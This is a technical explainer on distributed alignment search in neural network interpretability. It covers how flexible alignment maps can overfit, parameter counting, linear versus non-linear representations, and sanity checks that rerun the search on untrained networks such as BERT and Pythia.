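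As the network trained, simpler maps reached higher IIAs. In untrained networks, the search succeeded more easily in later layers, possibly because fewer random layers lie between the swap and the output, so the map has a simpler function to control. A similar task with six objects, based on the distributive law for "and" and "or", gave much the same results, with IIAs above 80% on many untrained networks.

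### Language models on the IOI task

For the IOI task, Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved at many points during training. The researchers swapped half of the coordinates at a middle layer and trained each map for two passes over a million swaps. The possible answers are the two names in the sentence, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

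Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size. It did best on the models that had not learned the task.

| Model | Learns the task | Non-linear IIA before training | Non-linear IIA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31M | No | Perfect | Reduced |
| 70M | No | Perfect | Reduced |
| 160M | Yes | Perfect | Near-perfect |
| 410M | Yes | Perfect | Near-perfect |

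Surprisingly, training the two small models lowered their IIA. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models saturate late in training, when their activations concentrate in a narrow range of directions and the relevant information becomes harder for the map to extract. Whatever the cause, IIA under this map does not measure how well a model does the task.

A perfect score on an untrained model also shows that the map transfers more than the sentence pattern. When base and source are both ABBA, the algorithm's answer is the right answer for the base, which an untrained model can give only by chance. If the swapped coordinates held only the pattern, the swap would leave the activation unchanged, and accuracy on these pairs would stay at chance. So unless the test left out pairs with matching patterns, the swap must have corrected the model's answers on them as well. Researchers could check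 for this by scoring such pairs separately, since swapping in a value that the base already has should not make a model better at the task.

The 410M model was tested at several points in training, and it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect at every step tested, including step 0. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000. At that stage, the model's predictions may have depended mostly on word frequency rather than on the rest of the sentence, which would leave little information about the names for the map to use. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training.

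The linear map's IIA, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the pattern linearly, but that they cannot formally justify this view. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they think even a linear map may learn part of the task.

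All these tests used new sentences but not new names, and with new names even the RevNets failed on the untrained model.

### Failed searches

Some searches nearly failed. For the untrained 31M model, the training loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at step 6,000 would have reported that no good map existed. The whole run lasted about 7,800 steps, with 256 swaps per step. Sutter and colleagues liken this to grokking, in which a network performs badly for a long time and then improves abruptly.

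For the 31M and 70M models, the search converged only with 64-bit numbers and a higher learning rate. Gomez and colleagues had noted that a RevNet is exactly reversible only in exact arithmetic, and that small errors build up with 32-bit numbers. These errors did not significantly affect the final performance of their image classifiers.

To check that the results did not depend on one model, Sutter and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on five other training runs of Pythia-410M, each with a different random seed. Most gave similar results. The model trained with seed 4 never learned the task. The search found no good map for the seed 3 model, even a non-linear one, although that model had learned the task. They attribute this failure to the training of the map, which they had not tuned extensively for lack of computing power. If they are right, a failed search with a flexible map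 is weak evidence that a model lacks the variable.

### The exception: the first object

None of the maps aligned the trained network well with the hierarchical equality algorithm that stores the first object, w. IIA stayed around 50% with the identity map, the orthogonal matrix and the RevNet.

The RevNet aligned the network with the two algorithms that compute equalities but not with the one that only copies the first object. A sound test might give the same result, but the theorem covers all three algorithms, so if its assumptions hold, a perfect map also exists for the copying algorithm.

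The most likely explanation is that the RevNet had too little capacity. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on the same swaps it was trained on, it fitted more than 99% of them with a training set of 1,000, but no more than 55% with the full set of 1,280,000.

By the rough count above, the RevNet has about five weights per swap for a set of 1,000 swaps, but only one weight for every 250 swaps in the full set. It did not need to store a table for the equalities, because a compact rule works for all objects.

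The first object is also harder to transfer than an equality. An equality has two possible values, so the map only has to sort activations into two groups. The first object, w, is four real numbers, and the map would have to transfer them precisely enough for the algorithm to check whether the source's w exactly equals the base's x. Training makes this harder by bringing together the activations of inputs that agree on both equalities, even if their objects differ. Consistent with this, the search found some alignment during the first half of the network's training, especially in the third layer, but the alignment faded in the second half.

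The exception shows why neither a high nor a low IIA is conclusive. A researcher with 1,000 training swaps and no test set would have reported over 99% for the first-object algorithm, which scores about 50% on new swaps when the map trains on the full set. A researcher with the full set would have rejected the algorithm, although the low score may only reflect the size of the map. The equality algorithms passed with this map, but the difference could be due entirely to how hard each variable is for a RevNet to compute.

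### Beyond the theorem

Theorem 1 assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the untrained networks or the small Pythia models. Sutter and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that a network that fails a task cannot implement an algorithm that solves it. On that view, every high IIA on these networks is a false positive.

The experiments also show that an ordinary training run can produce the failure that the theorem describes in principle. The RevNets learned from a limited sample of swaps and worked on swaps they had not seen.

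A non-linear map may still be right about a trained network. The network might store a variable in a curved form that no rotation can isolate, and a RevNet could then find something that a linear map misses. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do seem to use such a form, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. But according to the same paper, as of August 2025 there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. *Parasite Features* points to growing evidence of complex representations in models, and recommends more flexible maps and challenging tasks when simple methods fail.

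The 2025 experiments show why that advice is hard to follow. When a linear map fails and a RevNet succeeds, the network may store the variable non-linearly, or the RevNet may have computed the variable itself. IIA is high in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They advise using a linear map when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity case by case.

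## Restricting the map to linear functions and small subspaces

Most researchers who use DAS keep the map linear, so that it cannot compare objects itself. They also swap only some of the coordinates, so there are fewer parameters to train. Neither restriction rules out overfitting. How much each one helps depends on the number of inputs, the mix of counterfactual pairs and how the network stores its variables.

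### Counting the free parameters

It takes k vectors to span a k-dimensional subspace, and each vector has d numbers, which makes kd numbers in all. But many sets of vectors span the same subspace. Any invertible k × k matrix turns one set into another without changing the swap, so k² of the numbers are redundant and kd − k² = k(d − k) remain. BERT has d = 768:

| Coordinates swapped (k) | Free parameters | Share of the activation replaced |
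|---|---|---|
| 1 | 767 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 12,032 | 2% |
| 256 | 131,072 | 33% |
| 384 | 147,456 | 50% |
| 767 | 767 | 99.9% |
| 768 | 0 | 100% |

The number of free parameters peaks when k is half of d, because choosing the k dimensions to swap is the same as choosing the d − k dimensions to keep. With d = 768, the map has as many free parameters at k = 767 as at k = 1, but the swap at k = 767 overwrites everything except one direction. A small k limits both the number of free parameters, and so how closely the map can fit its training pairs, and how much of the source the swap copies.

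Published parameter counts are often much larger because software stores the whole matrix. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives 16.8 million parameters for a 4,096 × 4,096 rotation, but most of these don't affect the swap. Adding variables does not always add free parameters. When two equality variables get 8 of 16 coordinates each, choosing one subspace determines the other, so there are still only 64 free parameters.

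In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a more general version of this redundancy for variables that each occupy a block of coordinates and interventions that replace whole blocks. Any invertible change of coordinates inside a block, even a non-linear one, preserves the causal meaning of these interventions, as long as the researcher updates the correspondence between blocks and variables. The individual coordinates inside a DAS subspace therefore have no meaning of their own.

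### Swapping the whole activation

When k = d, the projection P leaves every vector unchanged, so the swap formula reduces to h_new = h_source. If the later layers receive no other input, the network gives its answer to the source. There is nothing to train, and the swap isolates no variable. IIA is then the share of pairs for which the algorithm's answer after the swap happens to equal the network's answer to the source. When k = 0, the network gives its answer to the base.

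In the two-neuron network for "and", when the researcher targets the first input, replacing both neurons agrees with the algorithm on 12 of the 16 pairs (75%), and replacing neither gives the same score. The correct one-dimensional subspace scores 100%. For the left equality in hierarchical equality, a full swap scores only 50%, because the right equality should come from the base, and the source's right equality matches it half the time. In the IOI task, a full swap would score perfectly on pairs where the base and source contain the same two names in the same order, because the source's own answer is then also the algorithm's answer after the swap.

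In a language model, researchers usually swap the activation at one word position, and later layers can still get information about the base input from the other positions. A full swap at one position is therefore a crude but real intervention. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, includes it as a baseline for comparison with DAS and with a learned mask that selects whole neurons without rotation.

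One of their tasks uses multiple-choice science questions from the easy part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right answer and looks up the letter printed there. If the researcher swaps the letter, the model should give the source's letter, and if they swap the position, it should give whichever letter the base has at the source's position. Another task, RAVEL, asks for the country, continent or language of a city. Half of its base prompts ask about the attribute that the researcher swaps, and the other half ask about a different attribute, whose answer should stay the same.

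These are the IIAs for the language model Gemma-2 2B at the best layer for each method:

| Variable | Whole activation | Selected neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: answer letter | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| ARC: answer position | 74% | 80% | 88% |
| RAVEL: continent | 62% | 71% | 85% |
| RAVEL: country | 57% | 65% | 67% |
| RAVEL: language | 56% | 58% | 70% |

Swapping the full activation is the crudest method, but it gets the best score for the answer letter, a perfect IIA. Its average across layers is much lower, at 63%. Mueller and colleagues discard every example that the model gets wrong, so once the swapped activation holds the model's answer, copying all of it always produces the right letter. A perfect IIA therefore shows that the answer is present at the layer and position of the swap, but not whether it has its own subspace.

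When some attributes must stay the same, however, DAS does better than the full swap. On RAVEL, copying the whole activation also copies those attributes, and DAS scores 10 to 23 percentage points higher. The gap between DAS and the full swap is thus more informative than the IIA of DAS alone, and measuring it takes almost no extra compute because a full swap needs no training.

### How much a linear function can read

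A linear function can fit any labelling at all if there are few enough distinct activations. Suppose a researcher labels n activations True or False arbitrarily and looks for a direction along which the True ones have positive positions and the False ones negative positions. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 counts the labellings for which such a direction exists. If no d or fewer of the activations are linearly dependent, which mathematicians call general position, the number is

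C(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1 choose 0) + C(n−1 choose 1) + … + C(n−1 choose d−1)]

where each term in the brackets is an ordinary binomial coefficient. When n is at most d, the bracket includes every non-zero coefficient and adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the total is 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. When n = 2d, exactly half of all labellings work. Beyond that the share drops quickly. With BERT's 768 dimensions, a direction exists for any labelling of 768 activations, half of the labellings of 1,536, and practically none of the labellings of 10,000.

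Letting the researcher choose a threshold other than zero has the same effect as adding one dimension. For the four activations of the two-neuron network, the formula then gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two missing labellings are "the inputs are equal" and "the inputs are different".

How easily a linear map can overfit depends on the number of distinct activations, which can be far smaller than the number of counterfactual pairs. Suppose the activation at some position in an IOI sentence depends only on the name there. A million swaps with 100 names would then involve only 100 activations. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, one direction can separate any fifty of the names from the other fifty. That direction would keep working in new sentences with the same names, but a new name could fall on either side. Widening a layer has a similar effect to removing inputs, which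 may be one reason IIA rises with width in untrained networks.

Choosing a small k does not help prevent this kind of fitting. A single direction can store a two-valued label, so the limit of 768 activations already applies at k = 1.

Cover's theorem applies only to reading a label, but DAS also has to control the output. If the direction that separates the two groups has no effect on the later layers, a swap along it doesn't change the output. If its effect varies with the base, some of the answers will be wrong. The n activations form n² pairs of base and source, and the theorem does not give the number of labellings of those pairs that a linear swap can produce, because that number depends on the later layers. Even a direction that separates an arbitrary labelling perfectly may have an IIA no better than chance.

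A map with enough capacity to overfit may still find a real variable. MIB's second multiple-choice task, about the colours of objects, has only about 100 training examples. Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so some direction almost certainly fits any labelling of that many activations. Even so, at the best layers DAS reached 97% for the answer letter and 93% for its position on separate test data.

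### Choosing the dimension

The simplest approach is to fix k before training. Sutter and colleagues did this for the IOI task, always swapping half the coordinates. The choice is hard to justify because the algorithm specifies how many values a variable has, but not how many dimensions the network uses for it. An equality has two values and could fit on one direction, yet the network may spread it over several. The researcher may reject a correct algorithm if k is too small, while the swap also transfers other information if k is too large.

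Researchers can also treat k as a hyperparameter and try several values, as Geiger and colleagues did. In ordinary regression, adding parameters never worsens the best fit to the training data. In DAS it can, because a larger subspace also transfers more of the source. IIA can rise as the subspace captures more of the variable, then fall once it captures information that should have stayed with the base. At k = d, IIA must equal the full-swap score. A peak at a small k is therefore a good sign, while a curve that keeps rising towards k = d suggests that copying the source scores well on these pairs.

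Trying many settings and picking the one with the best test score risks overfitting to the test set. On 1,000 pairs with two equally common answers, the best of twenty independent random guessers would score about 53% on average, rather than 50%. Luck in training can add to this small gain, and researchers often search over layers, positions and random seeds as well as k. Choosing the setting on a separate validation set removes this bias from the final test score.

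Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS to avoid the sweep. For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, they point out, a complete sweep would take 1,024 runs, and trying only some sizes could miss a real variable. Boundless DAS puts the rotated coordinates in order and learns where each variable's block begins and ends. While training is under way, the edges of the block are soft. If the block runs from b₁ to b₂, coordinate i gets the weight

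m_i = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β, the temperature, sets how blurred the edges are. A coordinate with weight m takes a fraction m of its value from the source and the rest from the base. Because the weights change smoothly with b₁ and b₂, gradient descent can move the edges at the same time as it trains the rotation.

For a block that runs from 0 to 100, setting β = 50 gives coordinate 50 a weight of 0.53 and coordinate 150, which lies outside the block, a weight of 0.26. At β = 0.1, the weights are 1 and 0 to many decimal places. Wu and colleagues lower β step by step during training and round every weight to 0 or 1 for evaluation, so the final test is an ordinary swap in a linear subspace.

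The loss as Wu and colleagues write it is the usual cross-entropy, with no penalty for a large block, so only the counterfactual pairs can keep the block small. If swapping extra coordinates spoils answers that depend on the base, leaving those coordinates out lowers the loss. But if the pairs are like the ones for the answer letter in MIB, where copying the whole source gives the right answer, swapping extra coordinates does not raise the loss. Learning the boundary saves computation, but training still needs pairs where swapping too many coordinates gives the wrong answer.

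Wu and colleagues divided 100 runs on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by whether the block had shrunk to nothing, which they took to mean that the location had no significant causal role. In the other runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the dimensions, and IIA stayed stable while the block shrank, so the information outside the block was unnecessary for the swap. But even a block this small can have a large capacity. It spans about 205 to 410 of the 4,096 dimensions, which leaves 0.8 to 1.5 million free parameters by the formula k(d − k).

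This makes the learned size worth reporting. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* applies Boundless DAS to six language models and lowers β from 50 to 0.1. Each diagnostic dataset has 14,400 examples, 80% of them for training. The paper gives the best layer and the IIA for each mechanism, but its text and tables do not give the sizes of the learned subspaces. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, even a three-dimensional subspace has 12,279 free parameters, more than the 11,520 training examples.

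### From rotations to other linear maps

An orthogonal matrix is a special kind of linear map. Any invertible matrix A could supply the new coordinates, and the swap would still have the form h_base + P(h_source − h_base), but P = A⁻¹MA would be an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection erases exactly the directions at right angles to the subspace it keeps, whereas an oblique one can erase any complementary subspace. Choosing the two subspaces separately doubles the number of free parameters to 2k(d − k). With d = 768, that is 1,534 parameters for k = 1 and 262,144 for k = 256.

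This freedom is useful when a network stores variables along directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose it stores one number, a, along the direction (1, 0) and another, b, along (0.71, 0.71), and we want to swap a without affecting b. An orthogonal projection onto the first direction transfers the change in a, but also 0.71 of the change in b. No orthogonal projection can both keep (1, 0) intact and erase (0.71, 0.71). The oblique projection that sends (x, y) to (x − y, 0) does both.

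The same freedom makes overfitting easier. For k = 1, an oblique swap measures the difference between source and base along one direction and adds the result to the base along another. An orthogonal swap has to use the same direction for both. With an oblique map, training could measure along any direction that separates the inputs and write along any direction that changes the output, even if the two directions are unconnected in the network. By Cover's theorem, a direction that separates the inputs is easy to find when there are few of them. Orthogonality makes it harder to combine unrelated directions in this way, although rotations can also find spurious variables of this kind.

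Jiuding Sun and colleagues introduced HyperDAS in 2025 to automate parts of the search that researchers had done by hand. A second network, called a hypernetwork, receives a description of the concept, selects the word positions to swap and constructs the subspace. Each individual swap is still linear, but the whole procedure is nonlinear if the choice of swap depends on the inputs.

In an extreme case, the hypernetwork could see both inputs and choose between a direction that flips the output and one that has no effect. It could then work out the algorithm's answer from the inputs and pick whichever direction produces it. Every intervention would be one-dimensional and linear, but the network under study would contribute only a way to flip its output. HyperDAS is not this crude, and its developers discuss design choices meant to keep it from injecting information. Sutter and colleagues still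 cite it among the sources of concern that methods based on causal abstraction may add information to a network instead of describing it.

Choosing positions by hand can have the same effect. MIB lets researchers select a different position for each input, such as that of the correct answer's letter. Finding that position requires knowing which answer is correct, which is part of what the model is supposed to compute. The rotation's parameter count doesn't include this help.

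### Whether networks store variables linearly

Restricting the map to linear functions makes sense if networks store variables in linear subspaces (the linear representation hypothesis). Sutter and colleagues contrast this hypothesis with a narrower and a broader one. The narrower one, the privileged bases hypothesis, is that individual neurons are the natural units, which would justify the identity map. The broader one, the non-linear representation hypothesis, is that a variable can occupy a curved region that no rotation can isolate.

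The case for linearity is mostly practical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists studies that found variables with linear maps in arithmetic, sentiment analysis, factual recall, game playing and several other areas. It also gives an argument from neuroscience that later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear function can read. A version of the paper that cites research from 2026 still states that nobody has found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. This lack of counterexamples is weaker support than it sounds, because the paper notes that the studies in its list all assumed linearity, and researchers who search only with linear maps will rarely find non-linear variables.

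The paper allows any class of maps, including nonlinear ones, in its definition of implementing an algorithm, but argues that many of the resulting claims explain very little. Its example is a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. One records whether the left pair is equal, and the other already holds the final answer. Nothing in the circuit records whether the right pair is equal, but this can be recovered because the right pair is equal exactly when the two variables agree.

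A non-linear map can therefore turn the circuit's two variables into a left equality and a right equality. When a researcher swaps the left equality, the inverse map computes the new final answer and puts it back into the circuit. Every swap succeeds, even though the circuit never compares the two equalities as separate quantities. No linear map can do this, because agreement between two binary variables is one of the two labellings of four points that no straight line can produce. In this example, restricting the map to linear functions leads to the conclusion that most people would find intuitive.

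A map that finds the variables a network uses should also help predict what the network will do with new inputs. The paper cites a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict language models' behaviour on altered versions of a task. It adds that the right restriction may differ between kinds of systems and tasks, so this argument for linear maps applies only where they predict well.

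The clearest counterexample still comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained these networks in 2024 and found what they called onion representations, in which each symbol has a direction and its position in the sequence determines the vector's order of magnitude. In a simplified version, the sequence "A, B" might be 1 × A + 0.1 × B, and "A, A" would be 1.1 × A. To replace only the second symbol, a map has to separate the 0.1 from the 1. But both positions use the same directions, so no linear subspace encodes the second position alone.

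Apparent non-linearity can also come from choosing the wrong variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a GPT model trained on games of Othello represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation in the same kind of model by looking for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A piece is black when it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or when neither is true. Its colour therefore again depends on whether two binary variables agree, which a linear function cannot compute.

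Circles and helices are harder to classify as linear or non-linear. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues described language model features that need more than one dimension, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a line with circles. Sutter and colleagues cite both papers as evidence for non-linear encoding, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites the work on circles as evidence for linear features with several dimensions. The two descriptions are compatible because a circle is curved but lies in a flat plane.

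DAS needs both dimensions of the plane. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). With Monday as the base and Thursday as the source, swapping only the first coordinate gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. Swapping both coordinates gives Thursday. A linear map with k = 2 therefore handles the circle perfectly, but a researcher who tried only k = 1 might conclude that the network does not store the day.

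Zaghw and colleagues generalize this distinction. They prove that the only changes of coordinates guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on a set of blocks are invertible changes within blocks, followed by rearrangements of coordinates that the researcher keeps track of. Curvature within a block, such as a circle inside its own plane, therefore causes no trouble, but mixing two blocks can. In one example, they replace the first of two binary variables with one that records whether the two differ. Setting the original first variable to 0 then means copying the second variable into the first coordinate, so the intervention depends on the current state instead of setting a fixed value.

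For linear DAS, whether rotations can separate the variables from each other matters more than the shape of each variable inside its subspace. Research from 2026 makes multidimensional subspaces look more normal. Zaghw and colleagues cite work on vision models in which concepts typically take up two to four dimensions, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* predicts that researchers will have to deal with geometries more complex than linear ones.

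When linear DAS fails to find a variable, the reason is often unclear. One task in MIB is two-digit addition, with a variable for whether to carry a one. At the best layers, DAS scored 35% for this variable in Gemma-2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level, and 65% in Llama-3.1 8B. They suggest that these models may lack the variable or store it non-linearly, perhaps as an onion. A more flexible map might find the variable, but it might also succeed by adding the digits itself.

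### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations without intervening on them. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, just as a powerful alignment map can. Sutter and colleagues list several remedies proposed for probes.

One remedy is to report a curve instead of a single score. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as Pareto probing, which involves training probes of different complexity and plotting the best accuracy at each level. For DAS, the horizontal axis could run from rotations with a one-dimensional subspace, through larger subspaces, to RevNets with more and more layers. Such curves could, for example, distinguish the 410M Pythia model before and after training. Both curves would end at the same height, but the trained model's would get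 close to it at a much lower complexity, because a linear map already gives that model near-perfect IIA.

The curve does not provide a cutoff, however. If the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold, every algorithm's curve eventually reaches 100%, so its final height does not distinguish between algorithms. A researcher would need a rule such as "95% IIA with fewer than 10,000 parameters", and the theory of causal abstraction does not supply those numbers. The researcher must also choose a measure for the horizontal axis, and counting parameters, counting layers and measuring how well a map fits random labels can rank the same maps differently.

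Description length could combine accuracy and complexity in a single number. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied it to probes in 2020. In this setting, a sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has all the inputs. Sending a two-valued label directly takes 1 bit. The sender can instead transmit a trained map and then only the corrections it needs, which take −log₂ p bits for a label to which the map gives probability p. The map is worth sending if it and the corrections together take fewer bits than sending the labels directly.

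Counting the bits needed to transmit the map's parameters works well against memorising. MoNLI has 10,000 training pairs for word entailment, so sending the labels directly takes at most 10,000 bits. A subspace with k = 256 has 131,072 free parameters and would need far more than that even at 1 bit per parameter. With k = 1 there are 767 parameters, which take 6,136 bits at 8 bits each, so the total could still be below 10,000. Voita and Titov also use a version that does not transmit parameters. The sender transmits the first labels directly, both sides train the same probe on them, and the probe's predictions let the sender encode the next batch in fewer bits. A map that memorises its pairs saves no bits under this scheme, because its predictions for the next batch are no better than guesses.

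But a map that computes the variable itself can take very few bits to describe. The main RevNet for hierarchical equality has about 5,120 weights by the rough count used earlier, which take 163,840 bits at 32 bits each. Sending the labels of the 1,280,000 training swaps directly would take about 1.28 million bits, so with near-perfect IIA, the RevNet reduces the total by almost 90%.

At the network's third layer, a linear map for the left equality cannot shorten the encoding of the labels. As in the earlier argument about totals, the network's confidence in True is the sum of one part from the source and one from the base. If every combination of the two equalities is equally common, this sum must add as much confidence to wrong answers for some combinations as it adds to right answers for others, so the average code length per label cannot fall below 1 bit. A comparison by description length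 would therefore overwhelmingly favour the RevNet, even though at this layer the RevNet repeats a comparison that the network has already finished.

Even an untrained network can pass this test. A map that is right 80% of the time, and assigns 80% probability to its answers, needs about 0.72 bits per label. For 1,280,000 swaps, the encoded labels and a map of the same size take about 1.09 million bits in total, 15% less than sending the labels directly. Requiring a short description favours general rules over lists of cases, but a rule for comparing objects is general whether it is in the network or the map.

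Two other proposals from the probing literature change the comparison instead of the penalty. One measures how well the same probe fits arbitrary labels, and the other trains probes without labels. None of these remedies ended the debate about probes, and Sutter and colleagues show that the same trade-off applies to causal abstraction. The right level of complexity is hard to choose because it depends on how the network encodes its variables, which is part of what the researcher wants to discover.

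## Running the search on untrained networks

A researcher can measure how well a map scores on an untrained network instead of deciding in advance how flexible the map may be. The researcher keeps the architecture, draws new random weights, and runs DAS again with the same layer, subspace dimension and counterfactual pairs. If DAS scores as well on the random network as on the trained one, the trained network's score is not evidence about what training produced.

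The idea comes from research on saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels supposedly responsible for a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from one method, Guided BackProp, stayed much the same when the upper layers were randomised. A classifier with random upper layers can no longer recognise anything, so those maps could not have been explaining its decisions, and the method was behaving more like an edge detector.

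To test a saliency method on an untrained network, researchers only have to recompute its map, but distributed alignment search (DAS) has to repeat its search, because there is no reason to expect an alignment map trained on one network's activations to fit another's. Both networks must get the same search effort. If the trained network's score is the best across three seeds and four layers, the untrained network's score should be too.

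### The original test

Geiger and colleagues ran this check on the hierarchical equality task. They froze randomly initialised networks, which got 50% of the answers right, and trained rotations on them. The input had 16 numbers, four for each object, and the width of the hidden layers varied. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA above chance. According to the blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, IIA rose once the layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input, and it reached 64% at 4,096 neurons, 256 times the input width.

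The trained networks in the same paper had only 16 or 32 neurons per layer. With 16 neurons and 8 coordinates per variable, the algorithm with both equalities reached 100% in the first layer, so at that width the gap between trained and random networks is about as large as it can be. Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. That seems fair for the small networks but less so for the widest one, where 64% is 14 points above chance.

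### Why width matters

Extra neurons compute more random functions of the 16 input numbers. These functions add no new information about the input, but some of them are useful to the map. Suppose each object is a single number, and call two of them w and x. A ReLU neuron that computes max(w − x, 0) and another that computes max(x − w, 0) add up to |w − x|, which is zero only when the objects are equal. Random neurons rarely form such a pair, but a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate |w − x|, and a rotation can pick out weighted sums. A rotation cannot compare two objects itself, but in a wide layer it can use comparisons that the random neurons happen to compute.

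*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports that transformers can perform structured, algorithmic tasks even when only their embedding layers, which turn words into vectors and back, are trained. A high IIA on an untrained network therefore does not prove that the map alone produced the score, because part of the mechanism may exist in the random weights by chance. Either way, the score did not come from training, so an untrained network is still the right comparison for judging what training produced.

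The map also has more free parameters in a wider network. It has 4.2 million when half of 4,096 coordinates are swapped, compared with 64 when half of 16 are swapped. With as many training pairs as in the main equality experiments, the larger map would have more than six parameters per pair. If the 64% score was measured on the training pairs, as the scores in the paper's tables were, memorisation could explain part of it.

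A baseline measured on a narrow network does not apply to a wide one. The random equality network was no longer at chance at a width of 4,096, and many language models have activations at least that wide.

### BERT with random weights

Geiger and colleagues did not repeat the check on BERT, although their MoNLI result is better known and uses a much larger subspace. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026) runs this test. It first fine-tunes BERT on 10,000 MoNLI examples and trains rotations at layer 9 on 24,000 counterfactual pairs, with one subspace for negation and another for word entailment. With 256 coordinates for each variable, three random seeds gave scores of 0.872, 0.892 and 0.952. The paper then draws all of BERT's weights at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 and runs the same search.

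| Network | 64 coordinates | 128 coordinates | 256 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, original paper | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, replication (best seed) | not run | not run | 0.952 |
| Random weights | 0.360 | 0.385 | 0.393 |

The gap is far larger than the variation between seeds, and larger than you would expect from the number of parameters. The map divides 768 dimensions into three blocks of 256, one for each variable and one left over, which takes 196,608 free parameters, or about eight for every training pair. Even with that many parameters, it failed on the random network.

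The BERT and equality experiments cannot be compared on one scale. The post says BERT should have been an easier target than the equality network that reached 64%, because the swap covers 256 of 768 dimensions, but this is the ratio of the subspace to the layer. The 256 in the equality experiment is the ratio of the layer to the input, and BERT's input is a sentence pair, which has no comparable width.

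### Scores below one half

The post treats the random network's scores as "well below chance", where chance is 50% for MoNLI's two answers. Scores that low should be puzzling, because with 1,920 test pairs, the number in the original paper, the standard error is about one percentage point, and 36% would be about twelve standard errors too low. An accuracy that low would also be informative, since reversing every answer would give 64%.

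The most likely explanation is that the numbers are macro-averaged F1 scores, not accuracies. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases of that class that the network identifies). Macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of these scores over the classes. If there are two balanced classes and a network always gives the same answer, the class it chooses has precision 0.5 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.667. The other class has an F1 of 0, so the average is 0.333.

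The post defines IIA as a proportion of hits, which would make it an accuracy, but it reports ordinary task performance as F1, which is exactly 0.333 for every heavily randomised version of BERT. The author adapted the original DAS code, and the tools in that line of work offer both measures. For example, Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* scores swaps with a standard report that prints both accuracy and macro-averaged F1. The trained BERT's score of 0.507 on shuffled labels is also consistent with macro-averaged F1, which gives about 0.5 when answers vary but are unrelated to the labels.

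Suppose a network gives one answer to a share q of the swaps, independently of the right answer. With balanced labels, its accuracy is 50% whatever q is, but its macro-averaged F1 is

½ × [q/(q + 0.5) + (1 − q)/(1.5 − q)]

| Share of swaps with the more common answer | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.500 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.451 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.405 |
| 97% | 50% | 0.358 |
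| 100% | 50% | 0.333 |

On this reading, the random BERT gave the same answer to about 97% of the swaps with 64 coordinates and about 92% with 256. Its output hardly changed, and its accuracy was at chance.

A plausible reason is that different sentence pairs produce similar activations at the position where the swap takes place. This position is used for classification, and its input token is the same in every pair. Other words affect it only through attention, which averages over the words and passes the result through two weight matrices. A random matrix with 768 inputs and weights of standard deviation 0.02 shrinks a typical vector to about 0.55 of its length (0.02 × √768), so two of them shrink it to less than a third.

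A rotation cannot make up for this. When one variable is swapped, the step from the base to the new activation is P(h_source − h_base), and the remaining step to the source is perpendicular to it. The new activation therefore lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the base to the source. If the base and the source are close together and far from where the answer changes, no subspace will change the answer. Non-linear maps don't have this limit, which may be one reason they aligned untrained language models perfectly.

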